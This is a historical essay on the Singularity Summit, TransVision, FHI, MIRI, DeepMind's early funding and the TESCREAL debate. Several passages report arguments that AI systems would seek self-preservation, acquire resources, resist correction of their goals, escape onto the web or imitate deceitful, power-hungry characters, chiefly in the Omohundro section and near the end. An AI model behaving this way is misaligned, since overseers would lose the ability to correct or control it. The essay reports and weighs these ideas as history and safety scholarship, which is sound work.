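Bostrom spoke at Stanford on "Artificial Intelligence and Existential Risks", and IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) records the talk. He said at the start that he would mainly discuss existential risks, and he repeated much of his 2001 paper. Badly programmed superintelligence had moved up from fourth to second on his list of sudden disasters, but he called the listing somewhat arbitrary. He thought the danger was easier to see if the singularity came very rapidly, but that a slower one could also be a threat. Unlike the paper, the talk did not explain how such a machine would go wrong, and Bostrom did not take up the organisers' suggestion that superintelligence might reduce other risks.

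Bostrom spent more time on why people neglect such dangers. He collected four published opinions on the risk to humanity, including his own figure of 25% and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% within a century. He admitted that all the numbers were more or less "grabbed from a hat", and that people who think the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. He then described an experiment on "scope neglect", in which people said what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. On average they offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If people's concern hardly grows with the number of birds, it may not grow much when the whole future is at stake. He told the philanthropists in the hall to keep this in mind, and listed Friendly AI research among the things they might fund.

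At TransVision in Helsinki three months later, he spoke about human enhancement. Each talk suited its conference, and he was still interested in both subjects, but in 2006 he spoke about the danger from AI only at Stanford.

### San Francisco, September 2007

The Institute organised the second Summit itself, on 8 and 9 September 2007, with the theme "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity". Tickets cost $50, including two lunches. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, explained that such an event would normally cost hundreds of dollars and that he wanted a large audience. TransVision in Chicago had charged more than ten times as much two months before. About 600 people came, according to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*

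Yudkowsky opened by separating three schools of thought that all used the word "singularity":

- **Event Horizon**, which he traced to Vinge: we would stand to greater-than-human minds as ants stand to us, so nobody can foresee what happens after they arrive.
- **Accelerationist**, with Kurzweil as its best-known member: information technology improves exponentially and will bring about the singularity before 2050.
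- **Intelligence Explosion**, the feedback loop that he traced to Good.

To show what the feedback might lead to, he imagined a mind running a million times faster than ours, which would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. He said the three ideas support one another but none requires the others. But they have different implications for safety. In Kurzweil's version, AIs do not take over, because people merge with their machines and become superintelligent themselves. An intelligence explosion could happen inside a single machine, and then a great deal would depend on that machine's goals.

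Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the most general argument for expecting trouble. He thought that self-improving AIs would come to behave like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. Such an agent has a utility function, which ranks possible outcomes, and it acts so as to get the outcomes that rank highest. Omohundro expected four drives to follow:

- **Efficiency:** the AI makes the most of its resources, using nanotechnology and replacing physical things with virtual ones where it can.
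- **Self-preservation:** it protects its utility function by building in redundancy and forming alliances for mutual defence.
- **Acquisition:** it seeks more resources, which could make it a dangerous competitor to people.
- **Creativity:** it explores new ways of satisfying its utility function.

In Bostrom's story of the machine that turns the solar system into a calculator, the programmers make a specific mistake. Omohundro argued that even without such a mistake, an AI would tend to acquire resources and try to keep running, because both help with almost any purpose. His argument assumes that self-improvement makes an AI close to an ideal economic agent. A machine with muddled or limited aims might not develop these drives so strongly.

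Omohundro's remedy was to teach AIs the highest human values, such as love and compassion. By his own argument, an AI would defend bad values as firmly as good ones, so the teaching would have to succeed before the AI was strong enough to resist correction.

Choosing which values to teach an AI is also hard. Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine an AI built by the ancient Greeks to preserve their values, which would have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. J. Storrs Hall, who had just written a book on machine ethics, thought fixed rules would fail for a similar reason, and tried applying the Code of Hammurabi to the Enron fraud. He added that a very intelligent AI could rewrite its rules, and he preferred to give it something like a conscience. Omohundro, by contrast, expected an AI to guard its utility function. Both could be right if the rules only restrained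 the AI from doing what it wanted, since it would then have a reason to remove them.

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, questioned whether progress was accelerating. He said that world GDP had grown by a steady 1.6% or so a year for a century, and that life expectancy showed no acceleration either. Kurzweil, who joined by video, replied that his forecasts were mostly about information technology, and that GDP figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey illustrates the point about quality with an Apple II, which cost $2,275 in 1977, and a far better iMac, which cost $1,149 thirty years later. This is a fair criticism of GDP, but it does not explain the life expectancy figures, and by saying his forecasts were mostly about information technology, Kurzweil conceded much of Norvig's point. Neither reply settles whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because Good's argument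 does not depend on past growth rates.

Other speakers were more cheerful. Peter Voss, who ran an AI company, thought AI would almost certainly arrive within ten years and quite likely within five. He asked what the equivalent of 100,000 scientists working around the clock on ageing might achieve. Goertzel repeated his Chicago proposal to raise AI pets or babies in virtual worlds, and this time Bailey asked what would keep a superintelligent baby with the morals of a teenage boy from escaping onto the web. James Hughes of the WTA pointed to the Storm worm, which had infected about 50 million computers and attacked those who tried to stop it. Bailey covered both meetings within two months but dwelt on the danger from AI only in his second article, which is good evidence of how far the meetings had diverged.

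### Larger bills and broader programmes

| Date | Place | Ticket | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Free | At most about 1,800 |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | $50 | About 600 |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | – | – |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | $498 | More than 800 |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | – | – |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | – | – |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | – | – |

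MIRI says the Summit usually drew over 800 people, but doesn't give figures for each year. The Summit thus kept a larger audience than TransVision even after its price had risen almost to that of the Chicago meeting. At the 2009 Summit in New York, Myers met two hedge fund managers who had flown in from London because they considered the singularity vital to long-term investment (Myers 2009, *Machine Intelligence*). Academic computer scientists were less impressed. A Berkeley doctoral student who had not attended told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the singularity.

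As the Summit grew, Friendly AI took up less of it. MIRI's list for 2008 includes talks on personal genomics and the X Prize, but no talk by Yudkowsky and no title on AI safety. In 2009 Anna Salamon of the Institute spoke on "Shaping the intelligence explosion" and Yudkowsky on "Cognitive biases and giant risks". According to Myers, the crowd's favourite was a talk on self-driving cars. The 2010 programme included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, as well as the magician James Randi and a talk on mice that regenerate tissue.

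Of the 24 items listed for 2011, only Yudkowsky's "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" names the Institute's main subject in its title. The final programme ranged from Steven Pinker on the history of violence to Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute on how people predict AI. Titles may not reflect everything a talk covered. AI in general remained prominent throughout, but the Institute was now putting its effort into a conference largely about other things.

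### The sale to Singularity University

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, which taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies, announced that it had bought the Summit. Kurzweil was the university's co-founder and chancellor. The deal also included the Singularity Institute's brand and the domain singularity.org. The university planned to add energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design to the Summit's programme. The Institute was to help produce some later Summits, but Timelines records that the new owner did not continue the original tradition.

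Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, gave two reasons for selling. The word "singularity" had taken on a broader meaning since 2000, and the money would help the Institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) said that the Institute had concentrated on "movement-building" for twelve years, using the Summit and the website Less Wrong to gather supporters and potential researchers, and now considered that work sufficiently done.

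These reasons are plausible, since the Institute had held a week-long workshop on logic and probability in November, before it announced the sale. Joshua Fox, quoted in Timelines, welcomed the deal because he thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the Institute. His description is too strong for 2007 but fits the later programmes fairly well. The Institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the buyer, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2013).

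### Succession or separation

The Summit succeeded TransVision as the main public venue for discussing AI risk, but TransVision continued, with meetings in Helsinki and Chicago. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Sandberg, Hughes, Kurzweil and de Grey appeared at both. Wendell Wallach, who had been scheduled to speak about robot morals at Yale, was on the Summit's 2007 programme. Thiel later held a fundraiser for eight organisations, where he offered to match gifts to Humanity+, the former WTA, on the same terms as gifts to the Singularity Institute. The Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* lists Foresight and Singularity University among the other beneficiaries.

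The first Summit's closest predecessor was Accelerating Change. Of the thirteen speakers announced for the Summit at Stanford in 2006, five had been on Emerson's partial list for the 2003 conference, also at Stanford, and a sixth was John Smart.

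## What lasted from the two conference series

### Bostrom and Sandberg at Oxford

The most important institution with roots in the TransVision circle is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 to 2024. Sandberg worked there for nearly all of that time. Accounts of FHI's founding, however, focus on a donor and a university post rather than the conferences.

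The donor was James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history, and a small part of it funded a few researchers for three years. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that Bostrom learned of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a dinner. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and says there was no single turning point.

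Bostrom could approach Martin because he already worked in Oxford's philosophy faculty. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a lectureship at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2003. By then he had published in *Mind* and the *Journal of Philosophy* on how to reason about one's own place in the universe. That work would have qualified him for an academic career on its own, so he would probably have had the same chance with Martin without TransVision.

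TransVision more plausibly helped Sandberg get his job at FHI. Bostrom wanted polymaths who could work on questions with no settled method. Sandberg was one, and Bostrom knew him well after seven years of conferences. Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience but still had to interview in July 2005, when he explained some neuroscience and showed that he could design websites. He started in January 2006 and lodged with Bostrom in the house of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Ough introduces Sandberg as a fellow Extropian and does not mention TransVision. Eric Drexler, who had been a keynote speaker for the Extropians, also joined FHI, so Bostrom was recruiting from a network much wider than one conference.

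FHI's early research was also closer to TransVision's usual subjects than to AI. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), the institute's first major project, funded by the EU from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Bostrom published academic work on two of his TransVision subjects. "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" appeared in *Bioethics* in 2005, two years after his keynote on dignity at Yale. In 2009 he and Sandberg published a chapter on the evolutionary approach to enhancement that he had presented in Helsinki. He had addressed the ethics of superintelligent machines in 2003 at InterSymp, a systems-research conference, rather than at TransVision.

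AI became a main topic at FHI only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became its own book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Work on enhancement, the part of FHI's programme that owed most to TransVision, largely stopped.

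*Superintelligence* was a bestseller. Elon Musk praised it and then gave what Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. Ough also credits Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with helping to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the standard method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 after what it called "increasing administrative headwinds" from the philosophy faculty. Its closing statement said that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres had taken up its once marginal topics. That description of the field is accurate, though FHI was praising its own record.

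### Wallach and machine ethics

Wendell Wallach was due to speak about moral decisions by robots at the 2003 conference at Yale. He was already writing about the subject by then, so the conference did not start his work on it. In 2009 he and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines*, a survey of the new field of machine ethics.

Wallach's real debt was to Bostrom. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Machine Ethics and AI Governance with Wendell Wallach* (2019), he recalls being invited to the first meeting of a Yale working group on technology and ethics, which Bostrom and Bonnie Kaplan had started. Bostrom left about a year later, and a year after that Kaplan had an accident and Wallach took over as chair. Bostrom's Yale post ended in 2002, so the group must have existed before TransVision came to the university, and it was probably the group that co-sponsored the conference.

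Wallach met Allen at a different conference, in Baden-Baden. Allen had come to the subject through a list of problems on which an AI pioneer thought philosophers could help, and an invitation to write for an AI journal (Allen, 2010, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*). Wallach had ties to organised transhumanism, which he discussed on a philosophy podcast, according to IEET's *Wendell Wallach Interview* (2012). But Allen and the working group were far more important to the book than one weekend at Yale.

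Machine ethics also took a different approach from Friendly AI. Wallach and Allen placed machines on a chart with two axes, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations, where a hammer has neither. A machine has "operational morality" if its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program its responses in advance. If they cannot, it needs "functional morality", a way to weigh ethical considerations itself. Full moral agency is at the far end of both axes. The Singularity Institute started near that end, with a highly intelligent machine, and asked how to keep its values good.

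The two groups had so little contact that in 2015, at an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, Wallach found that most people working on "value alignment" barely knew machine ethics existed. He then won a grant for three workshops to bring the two groups together. *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (Kumar, 2016) gives the recommended sum as $180,000.

### How DeepMind reached Peter Thiel

There is a stronger case that the Singularity Summit changed events. In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk in San Francisco on how neuroscience could guide efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). His opening slide named DeepMind, a company nobody had mentioned in public before. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and that the lecture was an "alibi" for a minute with Thiel, who funded the conference.

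Hassabis declined to speak to Hodson, whose sources were mostly anonymous, but he has since told much the same story. At a party at Thiel's home, he brought up chess, which he knew Thiel loved, and the tension between the bishop and the knight, which are worth the same but have different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year", Hassabis told the *New York Times*, as quoted in Business Insider India's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023). The two versions differ on what he spent the year preparing for, but in both he sought out Thiel deliberately.

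Legg apparently introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky seems to have introduced them both to Thiel. This account comes from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as summarised by the blogger millicosm in *Book Review*.

According to Hodson, Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. Business Insider India puts his investment at about $2.25 million, roughly the same sum at the time. It was the first significant investment DeepMind received, and Hassabis said Thiel had never before invested outside the United States.

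Few investors in 2010 would have backed a London company with no product and the aim of building AGI, and the Summit brought DeepMind's founders to one who did, Thiel. They had the idea for the company without the Summit. Mallaby traces it to a 2009 lecture in which Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030. The founders had also looked for money elsewhere, but the closest they had come to a real investor was David Gammon, a financier who thought of AGI as finding "God's algorithm" (Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*). Without the Summit, Legg might still have reached Thiel through friends, as he had once worked for Goertzel.

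Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million according to Hodson. The Singularity Institute had created the Singularity Summit to gather support for Friendly AI, but the conference had also helped to finance one of the leading attempts to build AGI. This suited Thiel, who had told the 2009 Summit that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising.

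### Chalmers, Tallinn and Tegmark

David Chalmers, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York. He had known of the singularity since 1997, but in a note to his paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) he writes that the invitation to speak spurred him to think further about it. Few speakers have said so plainly that the Summit led to a piece of work. The paper put Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into explicit premises and added the condition that nothing prevents it. Chalmers also asked how people might constrain the resulting systems or give them good values. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a series of replies to the paper.

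Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, spoke in 2011 and 2012, but he had read Yudkowsky's essays and met him by 2009. In 2012 he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the philosopher Huw Price, whom he had met by chance in a taxi in Copenhagen. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. In a comment that survives under the heading *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn says that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

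The physicist Max Tegmark spoke at the Summit in 2011, on the same programme as Tallinn. Three years later the two of them and three others founded the Future of Life Institute, which held the Puerto Rico conference that Wallach attended. The Summit may have helped to bring them together, but Tegmark already knew the subject, having written a note with Bostrom for *Nature* in 2005 on the probability of a doomsday catastrophe.

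The Summit also drew people who were not speaking, and it gave those who already knew each other's writing a reason to be in the same city. Zack M. Davis, a writer on rationality, first met Michael Vassar, later the Singularity Institute's president, at a gathering of Overcoming Bias readers after the 2008 Summit. The blog had begun at FHI, and Less Wrong later grew out of it.

MIRI no longer runs conferences and has given up its original plan to build a superintelligence. Since 2024 it has put public advocacy ahead of technical research, and it wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

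### TransVision after 2007

TransVision stopped being a regular event after Chicago. The name returned for meetings in Milan in 2010 and Paris in November 2014, as The Kurzweil Library's *Transvision review* (2014) records. Marc Roux of the French transhumanist association was the lead organiser in Paris, where Sandberg, Hughes, Vita-More and de Grey spoke alongside many French philosophers and writers. David Wood of London Futurists picked out mostly social topics for a review evening: inequality, the limits of the free market and alliances with other progressive movements.

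The French association also organised the next meeting, in Brussels in November 2017. It was a working meeting for European groups, as the Weesp meeting had been, and Pearce and Sandberg attended. Participants renewed a declaration from Paris that calls for a guaranteed income, wider access to anti-ageing treatments and well-regulated technology (Wood, 2017, *TransVision 2017*). The declaration mentions AI only as a threat to jobs, but it calls on supporters to join "movements working to reduce existential risks", which by then had their own institutes and donors.

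TransVision was held in Madrid in 2018 and 2021, and in London in 2019. AI risk had returned to the conference by 2017, but as one cause among many.

By March 2008 the WTA was inviting speakers on AI risk who had already appeared at the Summit. That month Omohundro, who had described the drives of self-improving AI at the Summit six months before, spoke on "AI and the Future of Human Morality" at a WTA meeting separate from its main conference (Self-Aware Systems' *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, 2009).

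### The dispute over ancestry

Some critics think AI research inherited ideas as well as contacts from the transhumanists. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement, argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that eugenics lies behind the pursuit of AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good, and longtermists hold that improving the far future is a moral priority.

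Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Earlier eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Transhumanists would let individuals choose their own enhancements, but in Gebru and Torres's view they still rank people by traits such as intelligence. The seven movements share members and donors, and promise a utopia brought about by AGI. Gebru and Torres argue that this is why so many researchers treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence, and why companies can talk of "safety" and benefit to humanity while their products harm marginalised people and concentrate power.

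Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, whose merit does not depend on the history of eugenics. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions. Nobody can write such a specification for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems with limited, well-defined purposes.

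The history of the two conference series supports part of their account. The same people moved between these groups, Thiel gave to several of them, and the Summit brought DeepMind its first large investor. There is also some evidence for the eugenic link. In "Existential Risks", the paper behind his Berlin talk, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less talented people would have more children, though he thought other developments would overtake such a slow process. In January 2023 he apologised for a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which he used a racial slur and asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the message disgusting and repudiated it.

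It is much harder to show that such attitudes explain why companies build AGI now. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected to the acronym because it lumps together people who disagree with each other and leaves out transhumanism's left-wing tradition. They have a point, since Bostrom and Pearce founded the WTA partly because they did not want transhumanism to belong to the Extropians' libertarians. Hughes, the WTA's former secretary, is defending his own movement, but the Paris declaration, with its guaranteed income, is hard to fit into the same ideology as Thiel's politics.

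A more general reply is that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Davis made a version of this argument in an August 2025 letter to the journalist Cade Metz, who had compared belief in the singularity to religion. Davis wrote that it is a mistake to sort beliefs by the kind of story they resemble, and that predictions about AI should be treated like other uncertain forecasts, by assigning them probabilities and seeing who turns out to be right. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI risk because transhumanists talked about it first, but it is weaker against Gebru and Torres, because they are largely asking why people want AGI and who gains from it, and a movement's history is relevant evidence about its motives.

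Mallaby explains those motives differently. While researching his biography, he found religious language throughout the field. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, burned an effigy of a malign AI in front of his colleagues, and Hassabis described understanding nature as a way of coming closer to "what I would call God". Mallaby thinks people talk like this because the prospect of such powerful machines is so hard to take in. If he is right, the resemblance to a faith could have arisen without the Extropians' influence.

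Some of the present arguments for AI risk do not need one either. Mallaby began his research thinking that machines had no reason to attack people, since evolution had not given them a drive to survive. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, persuaded him otherwise with an example. In it, a country fears that a rival's AI will attack its own. Humans would be too slow to respond, so the country would tell its AI to watch for attacks and make sure it survived, which would give it a survival instinct. Mallaby also reports that Anthropic considers Bostrom's best-known example, an AI that wipes out humanity to make paperclips, much too simple. Its researchers worry more that a model trained on human writing has learned to imitate deceitful and power-hungry characters, among others. They base this worry on how their models behave in tests.
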